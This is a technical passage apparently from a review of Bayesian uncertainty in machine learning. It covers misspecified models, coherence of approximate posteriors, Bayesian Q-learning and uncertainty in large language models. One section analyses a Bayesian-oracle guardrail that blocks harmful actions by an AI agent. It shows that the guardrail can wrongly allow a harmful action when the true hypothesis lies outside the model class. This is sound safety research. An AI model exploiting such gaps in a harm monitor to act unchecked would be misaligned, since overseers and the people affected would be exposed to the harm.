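In their simplest experiment, each data point starts with a fair coin flip. On heads, $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and $y$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero. On tails, both $x$ and $y$ are exactly zero. The candidate models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50 with constant noise. The best of them in KL divergence is the constant zero, which is also the true average of $y$, and the prior gives it substantial weight. The posterior still moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree as the data grow, and these predict poorly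 by squared error. With 100 points, deleting the roughly 50 that lie exactly on the true function restores a good fit.

The trouble comes from the models' constant noise level. If the scattered points have a noise variance of 1, the best single model has a variance of 0.5 everywhere and an average negative log-likelihood of 1.07. Predicting a variance of 1 among the scattered points and 0.25 at $x = 0$ would lower this to 0.82. No single polynomial with constant noise can make such a prediction, but a mixture of many wiggly polynomials can come close, because they all pass near zero at $x = 0$, where half the data are, and differ elsewhere. The posterior spread across bad functions therefore acts like noise that varies with $x$.

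This is consistent with Andrew Barron's 1998 theorem, which guarantees that the mean log-loss of the Bayesian average over all sample sizes so far exceeds that of the best member by at most a small term, here of order $(\log n)/n$. The average can satisfy the theorem by beating the best member instead of approaching it, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. This matters for judging Bayesian networks because negative log-likelihood on ordinary test data, a standard measure in that field, would look excellent in this experiment.

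The experiments use finite numbers of models and data points, so they do not prove that the posterior never recovers. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved inconsistency, but for a more artificial classification problem. With a single high-dimensional model instead of a choice among degrees, the posterior does recover, but only after far more data than a correct model would need. Moving the easy points away from zero and giving them a little noise makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

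### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1, called the learning rate, so that the posterior $p_\eta$ learns more slowly from the data. For the 100-point example, the method gave $\eta \approx 0.4$, a likelihood temperature of 2.5, whereas many image classifiers do better at temperatures below 1. These findings are compatible because Zhang found that lowering the temperature helps only when the posterior underfits, and the polynomials overfit. A user who knows only that a model is wrong therefore cannot tell whether to raise or lower the temperature.

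A small $\eta$ works because the slowed posterior is mathematically the same as an ordinary posterior for a different model, whose members have the densities

$$f_0(x, y)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x, \theta)}{p(y \mid x, \theta^*)}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $f_0$ is the true density of the data. At $\theta = \theta^*$ the ratio is 1, so this new model contains the truth, and the usual guarantees for correct models apply. The construction requires that every one of these densities have a total probability of at most 1, which sets an upper limit on $\eta$.

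Choosing $\eta$ by the usual Bayesian criterion fails, because that criterion scores the averaged prediction and so rewards hypercompression. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm goes through the data in order for each candidate $\eta$, predicts each outcome from the posterior given the earlier ones, and adds up the average loss of the individual members:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_\eta(\theta \mid D_{i-1})}\big[-\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big].$$

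This sum is small only if most members predict well by themselves. The algorithm keeps the $\eta$ with the smallest sum. In the experiments, it clearly beat standard Bayes when the model was wrong and was hardly worse when the model was right. However, it slows learning by a constant factor.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in the longer first version of the paper, say that standard Bayes is fine for users who care only about log-loss. They also acknowledge in their supplement that SafeBayes cannot handle every kind of misspecification. In the coin example, no fixed positive $\eta$ satisfies the condition on total probability, because the total for the rival coin is $\tfrac{1}{2}(9^{\eta} + 9^{-\eta})$, which is always above 1. The odds become $9^{\eta(h-t)}$, so slower learning only delays the false certainty. It doesn't help with extrapolation either. With $\eta = 0.4$, the straight line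 still predicts 2.83 at $x = 3$, and the standard deviation rises only from 0.009 to 0.014.

### Rewarding diversity

In *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2020), Andrés Masegosa aims to make the averaged prediction as good as possible, whereas Grünwald and van Ommen want the posterior to settle on the best single member of the model class. Masegosa argues that with Bayes' rule, the posterior concentrates on one member too soon.

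His argument starts from the inequality that the log-loss of an average is never worse than the average log-loss of the members. The Bayesian posterior minimises a bound on the average log-loss, so it gets no credit for members that make up for each other's errors. Masegosa proved a tighter inequality for any distribution $\rho$ over the members:

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[-\log \bar p(y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\big[L(\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_y\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\big[(p(y \mid \theta) - \bar p(y))^2\big]}{2\max_\theta p(y \mid \theta)^2}\right].$$

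Here $\bar p$ is the averaged prediction and $L(\theta)$ is a member's expected log-loss. The subtracted term measures how much the members' predictions vary. Both biased coins have a log-loss of 1.20 nats, so the first term is the same for every weighting of them and mixing them doesn't improve the Bayesian objective. The subtracted term is zero for a single coin and reaches its maximum, 0.10, for the even mixture, which has the lowest possible log-loss, 0.69. Masegosa turned the inequality into training objectives for variational inference and for ensembles, and reported that neural networks trained with them predicted better than networks trained with standard Bayesian objectives.

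This is convincing as a way to improve predictions, but much less so as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The even mixture of coins has a disagreement of 0.53 bits after ten flips or ten million, even though a fair coin's uncertainty is pure noise that more flips won't reduce. Also, the reward for diversity applies at the training inputs, so it produces only as much spread as is needed to account for the misfit there. In the straight-line example, if a spread of slopes accounted for all the misfit between 0 and 1, the standard deviation at $x = 3$ would be about 0.65, still far below the error of 6.2.

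### Checking the model

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013) that Bayesians should not expect the posterior to show that every model under consideration is wrong, because posterior probabilities compare the candidates with one another and always add up to 1. They thought statisticians should treat the fitted model as a conjecture, work out what it implies about data and try to refute it. The main tool for this is the posterior predictive check, which simulates datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one.

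The straight line fails such a check. With 10,000 points, the average squared residual should be 0.0100 under the model, give or take 0.00014, but the observed value is about 0.0156. A version of the model that learns the noise level would pass this check by adjusting the noise to match, but it would fail a check on the pattern of the residuals, which average −0.07 in the middle third of the range and +0.04 in the outer thirds. The statistician then adds a squared term, and the prediction at $x = 3$ moves close to 9.

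Checking can thus repair an error that Bayesian updating within the class cannot correct. But someone must choose a statistic that exposes the error, which is harder for photographs than for a scatter plot. Checking can also test the model only where there are data. If the data stop at $x = 1$, a function that follows $x^2$ up to that point and then continues along its tangent passes every check that the true curve passes, but gives 5 at $x = 3$ instead of 9.

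### Sets of priors and sets of models

Methods based on imprecise probability can avoid assigning a single probability to each of two functions that the data cannot distinguish. They keep a set of priors, update each by Bayes' rule and report the range of answers. Suppose the class contains the curve $x^2$ and a version that leaves the curve at $x = 1$ and continues along the tangent, and the set contains every prior that gives the curve a probability between 1% and 99%. Both functions fit data between 0 and 1 equally well, so updating leaves every prior in the set unchanged. The expected value at $x = 3$ ranges from 5.04 to 8.96 however many points arrive in that interval. A single prior would give one number in that range and a spread that depends on an arbitrary choice.

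Varying only the prior is not enough when the model class is wrong. If the class contains only straight lines, every reasonable prior leads to 2.83 after 10,000 points, so the range narrows around the wrong answer. The set must also include other kinds of models, but if it contains every continuous function through the data, the range at $x = 3$ is infinite. Using a set of models shows how the answer depends on the assumptions, but the user must still choose them.

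Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, develops this idea for agents acting in a world too complex to model fully. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and may describe only part of the world, for example "between 0 and 1 the outcome is close to $x^2$, and elsewhere anything can happen." The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. If the agent updates each distribution separately, it can abandon a plan it had judged best beforehand. The theory's update rule avoids this by also tracking how probable each distribution made the observations and what the agent expected to gain in the cases that did not occur.

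Infra-Bayesian guarantees require less than ordinary Bayesian ones, which need one hypothesis that describes the data exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis only has to contain the true distribution. A vague hypothesis does so easily, but it supports only weak guarantees about results. The work so far is mainly mathematical and does not provide a practical way to train a large neural network.

### A safety bound that needs the true hypothesis

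In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked whether a Bayesian predictor could act as a guardrail for an AI agent. The predictor would estimate the probability that each proposed action causes harm and block the action if it were too high. Averaging over the posterior could hide a serious risk, since a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1% that predicts certain harm adds only 0.01 to the average. They therefore looked for the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible, and proved bounds on the probability of harm under the true hypothesis.

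The proofs assume that the true hypothesis is in the class and has a positive prior probability. For independent data, they also need the hypotheses to differ in their predictions, so that the posterior eventually singles out the true one. For data that depend on earlier data, the argument uses a property of Bayes' rule. If hypothesis $\tau^*$ generates the data, the expected value of $1/p(\tau^* \mid D)$ never rises as observations arrive. It follows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

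$$p(\tau^* \mid D) \ge \delta\, p(\tau^*) \quad \text{at every point in time.}$$

If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, then with 95% probability its posterior probability will never fall below 0.05%. In that case, a guardrail that considers every hypothesis at or above that level will include the true one, so the highest risk among them is at least the true risk.

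Without the assumption, the bound can fail completely. Suppose the hypotheses are the straight lines, an action corresponds to $x = 3$, and harm occurs if the outcome exceeds 5. After 10,000 points, every line with noticeable posterior probability predicts an outcome near 2.83 with noise of 0.1, so even the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis gives a risk of almost zero. The guardrail therefore allows the action, although the true outcome is about 9 and harm occurs.

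One could make the model class large enough to contain the truth, for example by including every computer program and giving shorter programs more prior probability. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, its prior probability is about $2^{-1000}$, and the guardrail must consider every hypothesis above 5% of that. An alternative whose log-likelihood falls below the true program's by 0.1 nats per observation drops under the threshold after roughly 7,000 observations. But an alternative that matches the truth in every situation observed so far, and predicts disaster in a new one, keeps its probability relative to the truth however much data arrive from those situations. The guardrail would block harmless new actions along with dangerous ones unless the prior had already made such alternatives improbable.

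## Whether approximate posteriors update consistently and support decisions

Bengio and colleagues guarantee that the true hypothesis keeps at least a minimum posterior probability, but the guarantee holds only if every update follows Bayes' rule exactly. A network that keeps learning after deployment has an approximate posterior, which each new batch of data replaces with another approximation. A fixed test set doesn't test these updates, so a method can pass every test on one and still update badly.

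### What exact updating guarantees

Bayes' rule works in stages. If a batch $D_1$ arrives before a batch $D_2$, and the examples are independent given the weights, then

$$p(w \mid D_1, D_2) \propto p(D_2 \mid w)\,p(w \mid D_1).$$

In exact Bayesian inference, the posterior from one batch of data becomes the prior for the next, and the final posterior is the same if the batches are processed together or in reverse order. Exact inference does not forget, because the likelihood of the old examples remains a factor in the posterior. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves this even for a learner that no longer has the old data. The proof applies only when each posterior is an exact update of the previous one, so it does not cover variational inference or Laplace approximations.

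Variational inference with independent Gaussians can give different predictions when the same data arrive in stages rather than all at once. In a simple example, a model has two weights, each with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and observations have noise variance 0.1. One observation of the sum of the weights gives 2.1, and then ten observations of the first weight all give 2.0. The exact posterior mean of the second weight is about 0.1, and the predicted sum is 2.09. Variational inference gets the same means if it uses all eleven observations at once. If it uses the observation of the sum first, it sets both means to 1, but independent Gaussians cannot represent that one weight must fall if the other rises. The next ten observations then move the first mean to 1.90 and leave the second at 1, so the predicted sum is 2.90.

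The standard deviation of the predicted sum falls from 0.43 to 0.32 as the prediction goes from about right to wrong by 0.8. A program that abstained when the standard deviation was above 0.4 would have withheld the first prediction and given the second.

Bayes' rule also constrains what a model expects of its own future predictions. Before the label $y'$ of a new input $x'$ arrives, the model can average the predictions it would make after each possible label, weighted by how likely it thinks each label is. The average must equal its current prediction:

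$$p(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p(\cdot \mid x', D)}\Big[p\big(y \mid x, D, (x', y')\big)\Big].$$

A model is **coherent** if its current prediction equals the average of its possible predictions after one more observation, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. This is the martingale property. Suppose a classifier gives an image a 70% chance of showing a cat and gives each of two possible labels for a second image a 50% chance. If one label would raise the 70% to 90% and the other would lower it to 50%, the average is still 70%. If the other label would lower it only to 60%, the average is 75%, so the model's confidence can be predicted to rise on average before the second label is known.

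Coherence is closely related to exchangeability, which means that a model gives a sequence of observations the same probability in any order. According to *Model specification via sequential coherence and backward induction* (2015), every exchangeable model is coherent over time, but useful coherent models need not be exchangeable. Coherence does not require a prior either. Shirvaikar (2025) argues in *Prediction-powered machine learning for model selection and uncertainty* that one can judge coherence from how a model's predictions change as data arrive, even when the model has no distribution over its parameters.

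### Popular approximations under test

Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) give strong evidence in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?* that common methods break the rules of Bayesian updating. They tested variational inference, Laplace approximations, SWAG and stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling on synthetic regression and real image classification. The methods updated inconsistently, forgot old data when new data arrived in sequence, and violated predictive coherence. The researchers also describe networks that behave as if they had seen new data when they had not. They accept that Bayesian networks can do well on static tasks, but warn about using them for active, continual and transfer learning.

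Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, put numbers on one of these failures. Their procedure draws labels for some new inputs from the model's own predictions, updates the model on them, and records how far its prediction at a target input moves. Many repetitions give the average movement and the variance around it. The **incoherence ratio** is

$$\Psi = \frac{(\text{average movement})^2}{\text{variance of the movement}} .$$

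A coherent model has $\Psi = 0$ because its movements average to zero. The classifier that moves from 70% to 90% or 60% has an average movement of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0225, so $\Psi$ is 0.11. Computing $\Psi$ requires no test labels or exact posterior.

On eight real tabular datasets, exact methods had ratios indistinguishable from zero, and Laplace approximations had a median below 0.01. Nearest neighbours had a median of 0.47 on the regression datasets. BART, a Bayesian method that averages many small decision trees, reached 0.71 because each update reruns a sampler that mixes poorly. Pituk and colleagues found Laplace incoherent on other tasks, but the results are compatible because $\Psi$ varies a lot between problems and only the ranking within one problem is meaningful.

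Accuracy was a poor guide to coherence. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from small tables, had the lowest log-loss on seven of the eight datasets in one of its two versions. But TabPFN's $\Psi$ was at least ten times that of the full Laplace approximation on every classification dataset, even though the Laplace approximation was generally less accurate. Reason and colleagues also refitted the settings of a Gaussian process at each update. Its current predictions were identical to those of the exact method, yet it became slightly incoherent, which no score on a fixed test set could reveal.

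An incoherent model can be offered a series of bets that are each fair under its predictions but together lose money whatever happens. If $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the current prediction and the expected future prediction give to the same event, the greatest sure loss is $d/(1+d)$ of the model's starting wealth. For the drifting classifier, $d$ is 0.05 and the loss is 4.8%. Few deployed networks place bets, so whether incoherence changes their decisions matters more in practice.

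### Choosing what to label

Active learning depends on predicting how the model will update on new labels. A common rule is to label the example expected to most reduce uncertainty about a target prediction. The expected reduction can be computed as the current entropy minus the expected entropy after the update, or as the mutual information between the target and the new label. The two are equal for a coherent model. The table compares them for the image with a 70% chance of showing a cat, using two candidate examples to label, each 50% likely to be positive.

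| Candidate to label | Prediction after each possible label | Average | Fall in entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% or 60% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| B | 90% or 50% | 70% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The entropy rule selects A and the mutual-information rule selects B. Part of A's apparent benefit is a drift towards confidence that would happen whatever the label was.

Inconsistent updating matters in practice even for simple models. Reason and colleagues gave Bayesian linear regression 25 points and let it choose 100 more, one at a time, averaging results over 100 simulated problems. With independent Gaussian weights and the entropy rule, the model learned less than it would have from random points. With the mutual-information rule, the same approximation came within 0.008 nats of exact inference. Foong and colleagues had also found that variational inference did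 worse than random choice, but because the variances themselves were wrong. In the regression experiment the approximation was good enough, and the error came from the entropy rule, which relies on the approximation updating like an exact posterior.

### Predictions for several inputs at once

So far each prediction has concerned one input. A **joint prediction** gives probabilities to combinations of labels for several inputs:

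$$p(y_1, y_2 \mid x_1, x_2, D) = \int p(y_1 \mid x_1, w)\,p(y_2 \mid x_2, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw .$$

A joint prediction for two inputs must use the same weights for both. Suppose every network in one model gives 50/50 for both inputs, while in another model half the networks give 100% probability to label 1 for both inputs and the other half give 100% to label 0. Each model predicts 50/50 for each input alone. Jointly, the first model gives 25% to each of the four label combinations, and the second gives 50% to each of the two in which the labels match. If ten such inputs all share one label, the joint log-loss is 10 bits for the first model and 1 bit for the second.

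An agent that must explore gains a lot from trying one input under the divided model, because a single label determines all the others, but it gains nothing under the uniform model. Joint predictions also contain the same information as exact updates, since $p(y_1, y_2) = p(y_1)\,p(y_2 \mid y_1)$ and the last factor is the prediction for the second input after learning the first label.

Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed in 2022 to score joint predictions over several inputs. It generates classification problems from random neural networks, so the true probabilities are known. They found that some popular Bayesian methods were accurate on single inputs but did badly on joint predictions, and that performance in later decision tasks depended on the quality of joint predictions. Most benchmarks in this field, including Ovadia and colleagues' comparison under shift, score one input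 at a time and would miss such failures.

The same group defined **epistemic neural networks** as networks that take an extra random input, the index, which stays fixed while the network labels a whole set of inputs. In an ensemble the index selects the member, and in Monte Carlo dropout it selects the mask. Their design, the epinet, is a small network attached to an ordinary one. They reported that it made better joint predictions than ensembles with hundreds of members, with far less computation. They did not derive the epinet as an approximation to a posterior over weights.

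Reason and colleagues used a similar testbed, with 1,000 simulated problems, to measure how often incoherence changes a decision. They compared eight approximate models, including Laplace approximations, variational methods, deep ensembles and dropout. Under exact inference, the entropy rule and the mutual-information rule always chose the same batch to label. Under the approximate models, their choices differed in 26% to 80% of decisions, and the entropy rule's choices led to higher loss on average. A third version of the rule, the expected KL divergence between new and current predictions, led to a different choice from mutual information in only 1% to 20% of decisions. It is also easier to compute, so it is an attractive option when the model itself can't be made coherent.

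Across models, $\Psi$ predicted how much incoherence distorted the objective, with a rank correlation of 0.73 within a problem. It did not predict the loss from a wrong choice, which depended on accuracy. Bayes by Backprop and a transformer trained to predict from sets of examples had about the same $\Psi$, but the two rules disagreed on 80% of Bayes by Backprop's decisions, with a loss of 0.030 nats per disagreement, and on 26% of the transformer's, with a loss of 0.0035 nats per disagreement.

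### Exploration in Bayesian Q-learning

Reinforcement learning puts more weight on epistemic uncertainty than labelling does, because an agent that never tries an action may never discover that it was the best one. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward (with later rewards counting for less) from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training reduces the temporal difference error,

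$$Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. A Bayesian version treats these errors as Gaussian noise and keeps a posterior over the weights. The agent then explores by Thompson sampling: it draws one network from the posterior, acts for a while as if that network were right, and draws another. If the posterior is too wide it wastes time on bad actions, and if it is too narrow it stops exploring too soon.

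van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, looked for a cold-posterior effect in this setting. They ran ten stochastic-gradient sampling chains in parallel at temperatures of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the samplers become an ensemble of MAP estimates. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, average scores over 50 runs rose as the temperature fell, even on Breakout, the game for which the settings had been tuned at $T = 1$. The experiments used no data augmentation, so the main explanation for the effect on CIFAR-10 does not apply.

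On Deep Sea, a benchmark built to test exploration, the ensemble of MAP estimates solved the task more often after 200,000 episodes than the Bayesian agent at $T = 1$. This is unexpected, because cooling reduces disagreement between sampled networks and so should hurt most where exploration is hardest. Ten separate random starts evidently gave the ensemble enough disagreement to explore with, and the extra spread of the full posterior did not help.

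To test whether the prior was the cause, van der Vaart and colleagues collected the weights of Q-networks trained on 18 environments. The weights were much closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian (and is unrelated to the Laplace approximation). A Laplace prior with the same standard deviation clearly improved the agent at $T = 1$ without any retuning. A prior fitted layer by layer to trained weights did better still. On three games (Space Invaders, Freeway and Asterix), it made the agent perform almost as well at $T = 1$ as at $T = 0$. They fitted this prior only on environments outside MinAtar, so the gain cannot come from having seen the test games. Neither prior changed the results at $T = 0$ much.

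Changing the likelihood was less successful. Statistical tests rejected both a normal and a logistic distribution for the temporal difference errors in every environment, and the shape of the errors differed between environments. Van der Vaart and colleagues then fitted the likelihood to the errors of an agent already trained on the same game. This removed the cold-posterior effect on three of the four games, where $T = 1$ now beat $T = 0$, but the new agent learned nothing on Asterix. Scores were also well below those with only a learned prior, probably because the sharply peaked likelihood is hard to optimise. The method is also impractical because it requires a trained agent.

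Q-learning also breaks the coherence conditions' assumption that observations are fixed. The target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ depends partly on the network itself and changes as the network learns, so the same event may later produce a different target. Better sampling alone therefore cannot make the agent update like an ideal Bayesian.

### Whether useful uncertainty needs coherence

A defender of approximate methods can answer that coherence is the wrong standard. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the classical arguments for Bayesian beliefs are all-or-nothing. By that standard, every approximation is irrational. These arguments give no way to rank two approximations, so the user might as well judge them by the decisions they lead to. Reason and colleagues' betting loss and $\Psi$ do provide a graded measure, but their results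 support much of this reply. They define **action coherence** as the weaker requirement that incoherence not change the chosen action, and a drift that is the same for every candidate meets it. Exact conditioning in a wrong model is coherent and can still be badly wrong, like the straight line fitted to a curve.

In *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025), Duran-Martin and colleagues drop the posterior over weights and have a network learn the distribution of the next observation directly, updating it as observations arrive. On bandit problems (repeated choices among uncertain options) whose rewards change over time, and on Bayesian optimisation, they report decisions at least as good as those of classical Thompson sampling, with inference 10 to 100 times faster. This supports doing without a weight posterior more than it supports doing without coherence,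 since their method starts from the martingale property. The MAP ensemble's success on Deep Sea is clearer evidence that disagreement can be useful without Bayesian updating.

The reply is strongest when the network is frozen. A program that refers uncertain scans to a doctor uses only its current predictions, so it doesn't matter how it would have updated. The reply is also reasonable for a single round of labelling with a rule that tolerates some incoherence, such as the KL version. It is much weaker for a system that learns from a stream of data without storing it, because each approximate posterior becomes the next prior and its errors carry forward, as in the two-weight example. Reason and colleagues tested decisions that involve one update at a time, and they expect that the effects of incoherence may compound when an agent plans through many updates.

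## Bayesian uncertainty in large language models

Most of the methods that work on image networks do not scale to a language model with billions of weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needed about 61 million passes through a small image collection, while developers usually train a language model on most of its text only once or a few times. A full covariance matrix for 8 billion weights would have about 3 × 10¹⁹ distinct entries. Even a few posterior samples take a lot of storage, since one copy of those weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The variational optimiser IVON trained GPT-2 models from scratch, but the largest had 773 million weights.

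### A posterior over the adapter

Researchers therefore usually keep a distribution over a small set of weights and hold the rest fixed. The common choice of small set comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method of fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter:

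$$W = W_0 + BA .$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. Bayesian versions put a prior on the adapter and condition on everything else:

$$p(A, B \mid D, W_0) \propto p(D \mid W_0 + BA)\,p(A, B).$$

The formula treats $W_0$ as known exactly. The resulting spread can therefore reflect the uncertainty about the adapter that remains after fine-tuning, but not the uncertainty about the billions of other weights that remains after pretraining. If the model learned something false about a drug in pretraining, and the fine-tuning data never mention the drug, the sampled adapters will mostly give the same false answer.

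Three methods illustrate the main ways of choosing the spread. One is Laplace-LoRA (Yang et al., 2024), which fine-tunes the adapter in the ordinary way, fits a KFAC Gaussian around the result and predicts with the linearised network. Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama 2, Meta's open-weight language model, after fine-tuning on multiple-choice commonsense questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on these small datasets left the model badly overconfident. The Laplace step greatly reduced the calibration error and hardly changed accuracy, and it also helped when the test questions came from other datasets.

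BLoB, by Wang and colleagues (also 2024), learns the variances during fine-tuning, much as Bayes by Backprop does. It gives a distribution only to $A$ and keeps $B$ as ordinary numbers. Since $B$ starts at zero, the sampled update $BA$ does too, however noisy $A$ is, so the noise doesn't disrupt the pretrained model at the start of training. But for any input $x$ to the layer, the adapter adds $B(Ax)$, which always lies in the space spanned by the eight columns of $B$. Sampled networks can therefore differ in that layer's output along only eight of its 4,096 dimensions.

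Training-free Bayesianization starts from a finished adapter and searches for a single number, the largest noise scale that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance. The method needs no further training, and under certain conditions it provably matches variational inference. In practice, though, the noise scale depends directly on the tolerance, so a user who accepts a bigger drop in performance gets a more uncertain model from the same data.

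Most of the evidence for these methods concerns calibration on questions with a short list of possible answers. As with Laplace approximations on images, the calibration results are a good reason to use these methods when fine-tuning on small datasets, but they are weaker evidence that the sampled adapters disagree more on inputs the model knows less about.

An adapter's posterior is also small enough to serve as the prior for the next batch of data. Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on one book after another, adjusting about 200,000 parameters in its last attention layer. After each book they fitted a Laplace approximation and used it as the prior for the next, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier books. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model quickly got worse at predicting the first book as training moved on to later ones, while the Laplace version kept its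 loss on that book low. An approximate posterior can therefore help with sequential updating, although this experiment measured forgetting and not whether the uncertainty was accurate.

### Sampling one block of Llama 3

The same group sampled a much larger set of weights, 218 million of the 8 billion in Llama 3, in the experiment that Sommer and Rügamer cite as a success for sampling. Duffield and colleagues describe these as the last attention layer, though the number matches the whole final block, including its feed-forward part. They fine-tuned on science textbooks, running ten stochastic-gradient chains in parallel and keeping the last sample of each.

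In the test, the models predicted the missing last word of 100 scientific statements and then of their Samoan translations, which served as the unfamiliar inputs. The table compares the entropy of the averaged prediction with the disagreement between samples, which a single network cannot provide.

| Model | AUROC, total entropy | AUROC, disagreement | Loss on English | Loss on Samoan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
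| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 | 11.41 |
| One fine-tuned network | 0.80 | – | 4.20 | 9.87 |
| Samples from one chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 | 9.98 |
| Ten parallel chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 | 9.83 |

The total entropy of the ten averaged networks accounted for two-thirds of the AUROC gain from 0.80 to 0.95, and disagreement among them added the last 0.05. With 100 statements in each language, the sampling error of these AUROCs is roughly 0.02, so the last 0.05 is suggestive at best. The comparison also lacks an ensemble of ten ordinarily fine-tuned networks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from Bayesian sampling and how much from having ten networks.

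Performance in English worsened only slightly. The loss was 4.40 instead of 4.20, so the typical probability of the correct next word fell from about 1.5% to 1.2%. The loss of the ordinary fine-tuning runs varied by 0.14 between random seeds.

A single chain gave a more worrying result. Its AUROC of 0.17 is far worse than chance, which means that its samples usually disagreed more about the English statements than about the Samoan ones. A user who relied on that disagreement score would have trusted the model more in Samoan, the language it handled worse. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain stayed near one solution, so its samples were nearly identical and agreed even where the model lacked knowledge.

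Samoan is also an easy test case, because the models' losses on the two languages differ by more than five nats per prediction and a simple language detector would separate the languages almost perfectly. A harder and more useful test would compare true statements in a familiar subject with statements from a neighbouring field that the fine-tuning data never covered.

### How much error disagreement reveals

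Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what share of a language model's avoidable error shows up as disagreement. A model's average loss in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) has an irreducible part and a reducible part. The irreducible loss $E$ is the entropy that would remain even if the true distribution of the next token were known. For a well-calibrated model, the researchers identify the reducible part with epistemic uncertainty, because it measures the information in the context that the model fails to use.

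Now take an ensemble and write $\bar L$ for the average loss of its members and $L_{\text{pool}}$ for the loss of their combined prediction. Then

$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{spread (visible)}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{pool}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}} .$$

The visible part of the avoidable loss, the spread, is the amount removed by combining the members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine them by averaging log-probabilities and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, which lets them compute the spread from the predictions alone. If two members predict 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9, the combined prediction is 50/50 and the spread is 0.51 nats. If both predict 0.9/0.1 and the true distribution is 0.1/0.9, the spread is zero even though the avoidable loss is 1.76 nats.

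They applied this to 72 groups of public language models and to small character-level models of up to 170 million weights that they trained themselves. The cleanest groups contain models that differ only in their random seeds. Others pair models with different training recipes, and the largest pair has 671 billion weights per model. The test text came from a web crawl of August 2026, to limit overlap with the training data.

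Disagreement fell slowly with the number of weights $N$, in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ between about 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the model family. The invisible error, which is the avoidable error that disagreement misses, fell faster, with exponents of 0.17 to 0.33. A model ten times as large therefore has 17% to 37% less disagreement and 32% to 53% less invisible error, which implies that disagreement captures a growing share of the avoidable error as models grow. Disagreement declined much more gently here than in some image networks, where Fellaji and Pennerath found that it collapsed.

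The share is still small. It ranged from 5% to 15% across the seed ensembles and was 14% in the largest family of independent seeds, the 9.7-billion-weight Delphi models. These figures are on the high side because they are based on the highest value of $E$ that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider possible.

Nobody knows the irreducible loss of web text (the floor), so the share depends on the value assumed for it. The upper limit for the floor, 0.334 nats per byte, is the loss that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best model in the study, achieved on the same passages. Apart from sampling error, the true floor cannot be higher than a loss that a model has already reached. The lower limit of 0.260 and the central value of 0.317 come from fitting power laws to five model families with a shared floor. Inserting different floors into the Delphi measurements gives the following shares.

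| Assumed irreducible loss (nats per byte) | Visible share, 447 million weights | Visible share, 9.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The trend reverses with a floor of zero, as it did for all four public families in that check. A floor of zero is absurd because it would mean that text is perfectly predictable, but the trend already reverses when the floor drops to between 0.14 and 0.20, depending on the family. The claim that the share grows with size therefore depends on the power-law fit that rules out such low values. The exponents for the spread itself do not depend on $E$.

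The interpretation also assumes calibration. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the predicted probabilities of 45 public models and reduced the loss by less than 0.34%, which suggests that the models were well calibrated. However, the reduction from these particular corrections is only a lower bound on the calibration error.

Low disagreement is not a reliable sign that the model is right, since 85% or more of the avoidable error in these models produced no disagreement. One could fairly defend Bayes' rule on the grounds that a posterior over weights was never meant to cover the shortfall of the whole model class, but that doesn't make low disagreement a safer guide.

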